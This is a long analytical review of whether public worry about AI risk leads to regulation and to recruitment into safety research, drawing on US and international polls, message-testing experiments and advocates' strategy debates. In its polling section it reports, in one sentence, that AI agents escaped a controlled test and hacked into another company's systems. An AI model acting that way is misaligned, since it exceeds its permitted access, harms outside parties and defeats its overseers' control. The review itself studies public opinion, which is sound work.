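# Public concern about AI risk: its effect on regulation and on recruitment into safety research

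## The two claims and the steps between concern and result

Public concern about AI risk is the worry, among people who mostly do not work on the technology, that artificial intelligence will do serious harm. The feared harms range from lost jobs and fraud to human extinction. Pollsters have tracked this concern since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a growing number of campaigners are trying to increase it. Many people who work on AI safety think that if the public believes the risks are real, governments will find it easier to regulate AI and more researchers will work on making AI systems safe. Others argue that the concern is too shallow to change the law, or that spreading it speeds up the AI race that campaigners want to slow.

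The hope contains two claims. The regulation claim is that public concern leads to rules for AI, and the research claim is that it leads people to become researchers who make AI safer. Either could be true without the other. For example, a parliament could pass a strict law even if hardly anyone new entered safety research.

Advocates usually state the regulation claim outright. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has worried about smarter-than-human AI for two decades, reasons in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that elected policymakers want to please their constituents, so "the more the general public calls for regulation, the more likely that regulation becomes". *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's essay, goes further and calls mass sentiment "the forcing function" behind climate measures such as the 2015 Paris Agreement.

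The research claim is more often left unstated. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, comes close to stating it when she predicts that broad condemnation of AI progress would "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws". But she mostly has in mind people who choose to stay out of AI development. Someone who turns down a job at an AI company and becomes a dentist slows AI a little but adds nothing to safety research.

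### The terms

In polling, concern is the share of people who say that AI risks worry them. A man who tells a pollster that the old bridge in his town worries him counts as concerned, but his answer shows nothing more. Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues. The bridge has low salience for the man if he then chooses his mayor for her policy on rents. Political will is the readiness of enough officeholders to pass and enforce a rule despite the downsides. The town council has it if it closes the bridge for repairs in an election year even though residents complain about traffic.

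The gap between concern and salience is wide for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about AI escaping human control. Yet people in the five-country survey it draws on ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models of the day, and the companies that build them. It includes the newest model behind ChatGPT but not an email spam filter. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct it. A program that keeps deleting emails after its owner tells it to stop would be a mild version, because the owner can still shut it down. Technical safety research is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to check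 that they do. It is similar to the work of car engineers who design brakes and run crash tests.

### The two chains

Public concern leads to regulation only if six things happen. People must believe that the risk is real. They must take it seriously enough for it to compete with issues such as rents and hospitals. Some of them must then act by writing to a representative, joining a group, giving money or changing their vote. Their actions must put pressure on officeholders, which depends on where these people live and who opposes them. The officeholders must pass a law that addresses the risk, and an agency must enforce it.

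The research chain also begins with belief. Some believers must become interested enough in the problem to do more than read the news. They must then get training, because the work requires skills that few people have. Finally, someone must offer them a job, and they must do useful work in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of every 1,000 adults in a country worry about AI. One in ten of them gives the issue real weight, which leaves 60, and one in five of those acts on it, which leaves 12. There is a one in two chance that officeholders feel pressure from these 12, a one in four chance that the pressure then leads to a law, and a one in two chance that an agency then enforces the law as written. The chance that all three happen is one in sixteen, or about 6%, so a country where most people worry could easily end up with no working law.

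In the research chain, if 60% of a million adults again worry, that is 600,000 people. If 1% of them look into the problem seriously, that leaves 6,000, and if 5% of those train for it, that leaves 300. If a fifth of the trained find a post, that leaves 60, and if half of these do useful work, the result is 30. A campaign that raised concern from 60% to 70% would raise the result to 35, and even if every adult worried, it would reach only 50. If funders instead doubled the share of trained people who find a post, the result would be 60 with no change in public concern.

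Other guesses would give other totals, and the calculation leaves out at least three things. First, thirty people is a large number in a small field. Second, the shares can move together, as when a bad accident makes people believe, care and act in the same week. Third, persuading a few powerful people might be enough. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would bring a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for it. If she is right, a government or a company could act while most of the public paid no attention.

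The links do not always come in this order. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to mobilise selected groups first, because visible action raises the salience of AI for everybody else and creates what they call "policy demand". They also explain that a missing link matters so much because elites and institutions decide the outcome when an issue has low salience. The researchers expected this to favour the technology industry in the United States in 2025.

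### From wariness to campaigning

For most of its history, the AI safety field did not try to build mass concern. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe.

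Public outreach was a large part of MIRI's work for some years. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) decided to do less outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. According to its *2013 in Review*, it had begun cutting back the year before, when it entered talks to sell its public conference, the Singularity Summit. The change was partly a division of labour, as MIRI (2014) planned to leave most outreach to research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

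MIRI directed most of the outreach it kept up at technical people who might do the research themselves. Donors also targeted a select audience, on a larger scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over a decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, and that this created a pipeline of talent into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Awareness among these select groups did bring people in, which supports the research claim in a narrow form but leaves open whether concern among the general public would do the same.

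Grace collected the reasons people gave for being wary. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that slowing AI would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, leaving reckless developers in the lead. He also thought that coordinating the whole world looked close to impossible, and that agitation would make opponents of friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill kept safety on the agenda there. The researcher Steven Byrnes expected any push for regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Others thought the argument for AI risk was too hard for most people to follow, or feared that a frightened public would demand useless rules.

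Participants in a 2023 online discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, added more practical reasons. They said the field had been tiny and its researchers were mostly computer scientists with no gift for publicity. They also said that any list of demands would have become outdated every couple of years, and that for fifteen years the economy and health care had mattered far more to the average person than AI, with no sign that this would suddenly change. One participant had expected the subject to go mainstream and the quality of debate to fall, and had chosen to advise decision-makers from inside a company instead. Another rejected the premise, arguing that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT because of twenty years of groundwork.

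Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, though she had spent months arguing with friends about slowing AI down. She saw a double standard in people who thought they might design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She tentatively thought slowing AI was right, but argued only that nobody had good grounds for refusing to consider it.

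She pointed out that societies often hold back research and technology out of caution, as they have with nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. Coordination also does not need a world government. For example, no law forbids Victorian dress, but hardly anyone wears it because it is "not done". She argued that if the view that AI research is bad became fairly widespread, people who did not share it might stay away from the field too, and many places might pass similar local laws without a treaty.

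She answered the fear of losing a race with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten from the other. If the technology is safe, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. But if there is a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten, each does best by making the same choice as the other. If the other player holds back, building brings an expected loss of one and holding back loses nothing. If the other player builds, the expected loss is six from building and ten from holding back.

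On these payoffs, with *p* for the chance of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so mutual restraint becomes stable once *p* passes 45%. Above 90%, a player should hold back whatever the other does. Grace says that the numbers are made up, so the thresholds are not estimates. The example still shows why leaders' beliefs matter as well as voters', because two governments with the same interests will race or refrain depending on how dangerous they think the technology is.

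Her evidence is uneven. The examples of restraint show that rules and customs can hold back a valuable technology, which supports the later steps in the regulation chain. But several of them began with regulators or scientists rather than the public. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, and biologists themselves declared a moratorium on early gene-splicing experiments. Her evidence on whether the public can be brought to worry comes from conversations with drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, and from a quick look at surveys. She also noticed that people who agreed with her did not seem to think AI was the most pressing problem in the world, and the essay does not solve this salience problem.

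Events in 2023 moved more people than the essay could have. GPT-4 impressed even pessimists, and open letters about the danger made front pages. MIRI found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI had also lost faith that technical research would succeed soon enough, so it put policy and communications ahead of research to give researchers more time. On that view, the research claim depends on the regulation claim, because new recruits help only if somebody slows the companies down.

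Protests also began. Holly Elmore, who organises for a pause in AI development, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, both attended a demonstration at Meta's building in San Francisco in September 2023. Around that time, they and jacobjacob debated protest as a tactic in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

The reversal was never complete. A dissenting note in MIRI's own announcement argued that solid research should be used to persuade lab leaders and scientific advisers, and that little could be expected from regulation within three years. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, some said that neglecting policy had been a mistake, and some said the same of the campaign for a pause. By 2026, funding had started to go to the campaigners. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a turn to video for a mass audience. The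 campaign group ControlAI, for example, sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* urges the field to take up ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance because they connect with loss of control.

### What would count as evidence

A view count measures exposure, which comes before the first link. Timing is also weak evidence. *Effective AI Outreach* credits advocacy and the open letters with helping to bring about Britain's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI. But in the same year GPT-4 came out and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a warning about extinction, so governments had reasons to act that had little to do with voters. It is more useful to compare places or groups that differ in concern but are otherwise alike. For safety research,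 the question is how many recruits would have joined without public concern.

| Link | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (both chains) | Differently worded polls agree, and answers last | A small change of wording swings the result |
| Salience | People name AI unprompted as a top problem, or vote on it | AI stays near the bottom when people rank issues |
| Action | People who hear a message call, donate or turn out more than a comparison group | People promise to act and then do not |
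| Pressure | Officeholders change position after constituents press them | Officeholders vote alike in worried and unworried districts |
| Law | Bills pass where AI is salient and fail where it is not | Popular bills die, or laws pass with no public push |
| Enforcement | Agencies inspect and fine, and companies change what they do | Governments delay, weaken or fail to fund the rules |
| Interest | Applications rise with public attention, and faster than in neighbouring fields | Attention rises and applications do not |
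| Training | Newcomers who came through public awareness finish their courses | Courses lack the mentors to take them |
| A post | Employers hire them for safety work | They end up building more capable AI, or leave |
| Useful work | Developers or regulators use their results | Their papers change nothing that anyone builds or checks |

Advocates disagree about how good a law has to be to count as a success. Grace thinks clumsy rules would be enough, since badly aimed regulation slows whole industries all the time. MIRI fears that ordinary politics will reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise, and holds that legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone. Little more than public dislike of AI is needed if Grace is right. If MIRI is right, officeholders must have followed the argument to its conclusion, and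 polls of voters don't measure that.

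## What the public believes about AI risk, and how much it weighs

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, that the government has done too little to regulate it and that it could escape human control. Universities, news organisations and campaign groups have all found majorities like these, so there is fairly strong evidence that the public holds the beliefs that might affect regulation and recruitment. But the size of the majority varies by tens of percentage points with the wording, and very few of the questions measure how important people consider AI risk relative to other issues.

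### The main American polls

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research nonprofit, surveyed 2,444 American adults online in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21% did not. It also estimated that 51% supported a pause in some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. Yet 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the opposite.

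Three years later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, ran that survey from 17 February to 20 March 2026. It repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people, and 68% said "too little", according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That rise is small enough to be chance.

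A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run Fox News's polls of registered voters. In December 2025, about eight in ten of 1,001 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development that would keep America ahead of countries like China, and 63% were extremely or very worried about AI. In January 2026, six in ten of 1,005 voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly (Fox News, 2026). In May, 40% of another 1,002 voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Fox News, 2026).

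Two more polls came out shortly before the midterm election. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked adults whether AI was developing "too fast", "too slow" or at about the right speed. 64% chose "too fast" and 8% chose "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Then, in a six-day Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 57% also thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough, or at all.

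### How the question changes the answer

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when. For example, Monmouth University found in January 2023 that just 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48% that April. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which Rethink Priorities suspected made people imagine a hostile machine. Rethink Priorities also offered more finely graded answer options. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 18% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Someone could therefore use these polls to argue that Americans have either soured on AI or warmed to it, depending on which 2023 figure they start from.

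Support for a pause varied less between polls. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, and one version of its question mentioned an open letter with more than a thousand signatures. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour when it told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Even in that poll, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

When a poll makes people choose between two policies, support for one can depend heavily on what the other is. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Offered a ban on systems more powerful than today's or no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% the standards. Campaigners for and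 against a ban could therefore each quote a favourable figure from the same poll. The institute found the same effect when it asked about local data centres, where it kept the wording of the ban identical. Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules instead of one without.

Voters preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation (by 78% to 8%), which is consistent with an actual order of preference. But the 78% should be read with the wording in mind. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for anything illegal. A legislator who has to defend a particular bill, with costs and exemptions, learns little from the 8% who chose no regulation.

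The institute's highest figures came from three statements that voters could agree or disagree with. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that the risk of losing control is serious and Congress should address it, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing meant favouring caution in all three cases, so acquiescence could only raise the totals. A fairer test would give half the sample the opposite statement, for instance that companies should be free to build such systems. When the institute asked voters whether they supported or opposed single proposals, 59% to 71% were in favour. The proposals also differed from the statements in content, so it is unclear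 how much of the gap acquiescence explains.

Answer scales have a similar effect. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 85% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about losing human oversight. Respondents could choose from three levels of concern and one option for no concern. Without the 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned, the total is 58%.

Poll results differ most with how likely the harm has to be to count. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI *could* put humankind's future at risk. The same month, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked adults how high the risk of human extinction was, and a third called it a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table adds a May 2023 poll reported in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans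 say* (2023).

| What people said about AI | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the likeliest cause of human extinction on a short list | April 2023 | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | April 2023 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| The same, within 50 years | April 2023 | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| There is a "high risk" of human extinction | October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
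| It is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no date given | Spring 2023 | 44% | YouGov |
| It could threaten civilization | May 2023 | 61% | Reuters |
| It could get out of control and risk humankind's future | October 2026 | 62% | Reuters |
| The risk of losing control is serious and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it | June 2026 | 84% | AI Policy Institute |

A person with one steady opinion could count as worried in the lower rows but not in the upper ones. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone this century might well agree that it *could* do so and that Congress should act, while calling the risk low and ranking nuclear war above it.

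A sponsor influences poll results mostly through its choice of questions and headlines. The AI Policy Institute says that YouGov repeated a set of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. That is reassuring about the institute's volunteer panels, but YouGov used the same wording, so the repeat could not show whether the wording was slanted. Polls by organisations that are not campaigning on the issue provide better support. For example, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 68% of adults in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety. That is close to Annenberg's figures and well below the institute's 86%.

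### A flat line through a summer of accidents

In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and prominent researchers publicly warned of extinction. One might have expected people who already feared losing control of AI to become more afraid after seeing a small example of it. The figure in the May 2023 poll was also similar, at 61%, although that poll asked all adults a different question.

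The August 2025 survey covered 4,446 adults with a margin of error of 1.5 points (Ipsos, 2025), so sampling error alone could hardly hide a large rise. The word "could" in the question is a better explanation. Someone who saw a 5% chance of AI getting out of control in 2025, and a 20% chance after the accidents, would have answered yes both times. The share answering yes rises only when people go from thinking it impossible to thinking it possible, and many of those open to the idea had probably done so by 2025.

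Four other poll series differ on the level of concern, but all show it rising, mostly before the accidents. TechSpot (2026) reported that the Pew Research Center found 52% of adults "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. In the Fox News poll, the share who were extremely or very worried rose seven points in two years to 63%, and rose 13 points among voters under 30. A survey in Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) put concern at only 33%, up from 30% the year before. In a survey described in Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026), people had to choose between AI's potential to improve life and its risks, and more chose the risks in 2026 than in 2020.

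There is less evidence about public opinion since the accidents. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. The September sample was 1,277 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly three points, so the rise may be noise. In the same poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, but there are no earlier figures for comparison. The accidents may have made worried people more worried, or made the issue matter more to them, without changing the 62%.

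The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI, is sometimes credited with finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The announcement of its survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), does not support this. It covers one round of questions to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, and gives no earlier round for comparison. The 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, were still citing polls that put concern about loss of control at around 60%. The supposed fall deserves no weight unless two surveys with the same wording in the same countries show it. Even then, it could not be compared directly with the Reuters/Ipsos trend, which covers only American voters and measures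 whether they think a disaster is possible.

### Parties, ages and countries

Majorities in both American parties support regulation, but Democrats are usually more worried. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans told Reuters and Ipsos they supported stricter regulation, while 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a "high risk" of extinction.

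The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and on its own questions they often are. Democrats and Republicans differed by five points on the off switch and by one on building only AI that companies can control. This is partly because two groups can't differ much when nearly everyone in both says yes. To answer Annenberg's question, people also had to judge what the government has done, and some Republicans may not want to criticise a Republican administration. That can't explain the gap in the AP-NORC poll, which asked about the speed of AI development rather than the president's performance.

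AI is still less partisan than most issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In April 2026, 51% of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party.

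Which age group is more worried about AI depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In a Fox News poll, 84% of older voters said regulation was urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. But in Annenberg's summer survey younger people were more pessimistic, with 47% of those under 30 expecting AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

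The broadest international comparison is the Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey that covered 32 countries in 2026. Respondents say whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. According to Ipsos (2026), 65% of people in North America were nervous and 29% excited. In Europe 50% were nervous and 39% excited, and in Latin America 47% were nervous and 56% excited. Excitement was highest in the Asia-Pacific region, at 64%, but 52% there were nervous, so at least 16% were both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that Britain was closer to North America than to the rest of Europe, with 62% nervous and 29% excited.

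Dreksler and colleagues likewise found that people in China and India were often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons. A movement that relies on public worry would have less concern to draw on in those two countries. But the Ipsos question is a poor measure of views on catastrophe, because people who say they are nervous may be thinking of everyday uses of AI, such as a bank's chatbot.

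The trend is slow here as well. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and little movement since. The average share of people who were nervous about AI was 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and 50% in 2026, but Ipsos changed the set of countries in between. The share who thought that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years.

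### How much the worry weighs

Every survey question so far mentions AI. An open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, measures salience better because people have to think of AI themselves. A closed list is the next best measure, and AI ranked low on the one that Trippenbach and colleagues used.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which also ranked behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics. Rethink Priorities cautioned that it had no figures for daily worry about other issues, and the survey can't show how people felt after the accidents of 2026. It does show that the same public could favor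 a federal regulator by 70% to 21% while worrying little about AI from day to day.

More recent measures of importance are weaker than they look. The 77% who told Fox News that AI regulation was urgent did not have to rank it against other issues. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own views. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, which did include a comparison, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). But that question covered only threats to workers, and people also care about immigration for other reasons.

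Poll questions about trade-offs also help show how much concern about AI weighs with people, but the answers conflict. In September 2026, 73% of adults told Reuters and Ipsos that it was more important for America to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults the same month. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and people preferred slowing AI to stopping it. But most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. An officeholder could therefore cite public opinion to justify voting either for or against a strict safety law.

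People seldom name loss of control first when they describe their worries about AI in their own words. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, the main themes were economic effects, then misinformation and the erosion of truth, then the decline of human skills and critical thinking. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 respondents, Americans who called AI unsafe mostly said that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation. The last reason is closest to what safety researchers fear, though respondents may have meant control of companies as much as control of machines. But when AP-NORC asked about control directly, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many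 as said so of protecting workers.

Even on jobs, fewer people worry about themselves than about workers in general. In August 2025, 71% of adults told Reuters and Ipsos that they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. In June 2026, 53% feared that it could cost them or someone in their household a job, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). In an Annenberg survey in early 2026, 29% of all adults, or 41% of those in work, said they were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. The three questions differ in more than whose job is at risk, but the pattern fits a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 53% of voters said that AI had not made much difference in their lives.

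Data centres are the exception. Between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, about four months apart, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Opposition rose by a similar margin among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, which shows that individuals had changed their minds. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise, and the share who wanted more regulation barely moved.

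## Which messages move people from worry to action

Data centres provoke more opposition than most other worries about AI. In the largest experiment on campaign messages, British adults were likewise most willing to act after reading about AI's damage to the environment and least willing after reading about human extinction. Extinction also came last in an American test. But both tests measured small or hypothetical actions, and a warning of extinction brought hundreds of volunteers into one campaign group in September 2026, after an accident had made such warnings easier to believe.

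### Eleven arguments compared

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab compared 11 arguments about the harms of AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The lab randomly assigned the arguments people read, so differences in their answers should come from the arguments rather than from who read them. It also preregistered the trial, recording its planned analysis in advance.

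On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The result for jobs is surprising because people mention jobs unprompted more often than any other harm. The lab also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it.

The index sets the best argument, the environmental one, at 100 and scores the others relative to it, so it shows how the arguments compare but not how strong any of them is. Suppose zero on the index means no effect, and the environmental argument persuaded 20 in every 100 readers to act who would otherwise have done nothing. The extinction argument, which scored 14, then persuaded about three in 100. But the scores would be the same if the environmental argument persuaded only one reader in 100 and the extinction argument one in 700, too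 few for a campaign to build a movement on.

The scores alone also don't show how much of the ranking is due to chance. If each participant read one argument and the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read each. With groups that small, two petition-signing rates of around 25% would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more trustworthy than the order in the middle.

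The petition is the better measure in one respect, because people did something instead of predicting what they would do. But signing took only a moment, and the total does not show which arguments produced the signatures or how many people would have signed without reading anything. Social Change Lab had anticipated part of this problem in its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. The proposal listed the risk that messages that work in an experiment would not mobilise people outside it. It also included an American study, and Americans might rank the arguments differently.

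Environmental messages can help AI companies too. In an online experiment on AI and energy use, the economist Abel Brodeur and his colleagues found that negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. Positive messages raised support for subsidies and made consumers more interested in appliances that use AI. It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. A company that can show that its AI saves electricity might therefore regain some of the support it lost to a campaign about data centres.

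### Anger, and the belief that acting works

In the Social Change Lab trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, rather than fear or anxiety. But the lab randomly assigned the arguments, not the emotions people felt. People who are quick to get angry about AI may also be people who sign petitions on many issues, so the result does not prove that making an audience angrier would help a campaign.

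Anger would still help to explain the ranking, because people usually get angry at somebody. Waging Nonviolence reports that officials in the Dutch town of Zeewolde negotiated with Meta over a huge data centre for two years while keeping the company's name out of public records. Residents who found out knew whom to blame. Human extinction gives people a less obvious target for anger, because it hasn't happened and the people who might cause it say they are trying to prevent it.

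Some of the anger is about who benefits from AI. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* quotes a former teacher in Lancashire: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Trippenbach and colleagues found similar distrust in their five-country survey, where 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. People on lower incomes were more worried about AI than average. The researchers suggest that people in this group see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them.

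People also need to think that acting will achieve something. A study described in Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate* found that showing people what earlier collective action had achieved was one of the best ways to get them to act together, and that making them feel guilty did not work. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates and researchers, likewise recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm. Opponents of data centres have far more recent victories to point to than people who want to stop superintelligence.

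### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why the extinction message has not produced a mass movement. First, people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview and play down or reject the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias, so they may find it unrealistic that a self-improving AI could become uncontrollable within months. Third, people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

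Their evidence for these mechanisms comes from other subjects, including cancer care, advertising and memory. They call the application to AI "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence for it.

One of the researchers' own examples counts against the first reason, fear of death. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, almost certainly reminded viewers of death, yet the researchers credit it with mobilising the public. They explain that people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many still remembered the Second World War, which fits their point about personal experience. But if familiarity was enough to overcome the fear of death in 1983, that fear may not be the main obstacle now.

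Most people also don't reject the extinction warning when pollsters put it to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Agreeing didn't commit anyone to act, so some of these people may have said yes and then put the subject out of their minds, as terror management theory would predict. Others may have been willing to help but not known how.

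Trippenbach and colleagues also present data on searches about AI. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level in May 2023, when researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. News of this death therefore seems to have prompted more interest in regulation than years of warnings about risks to humanity. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation. People who fear losing control of AI also might not search for "AI extinction".

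An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also did well and existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those weapons could also kill millions of people, so the scale of a disaster may matter less than whether people can picture it.

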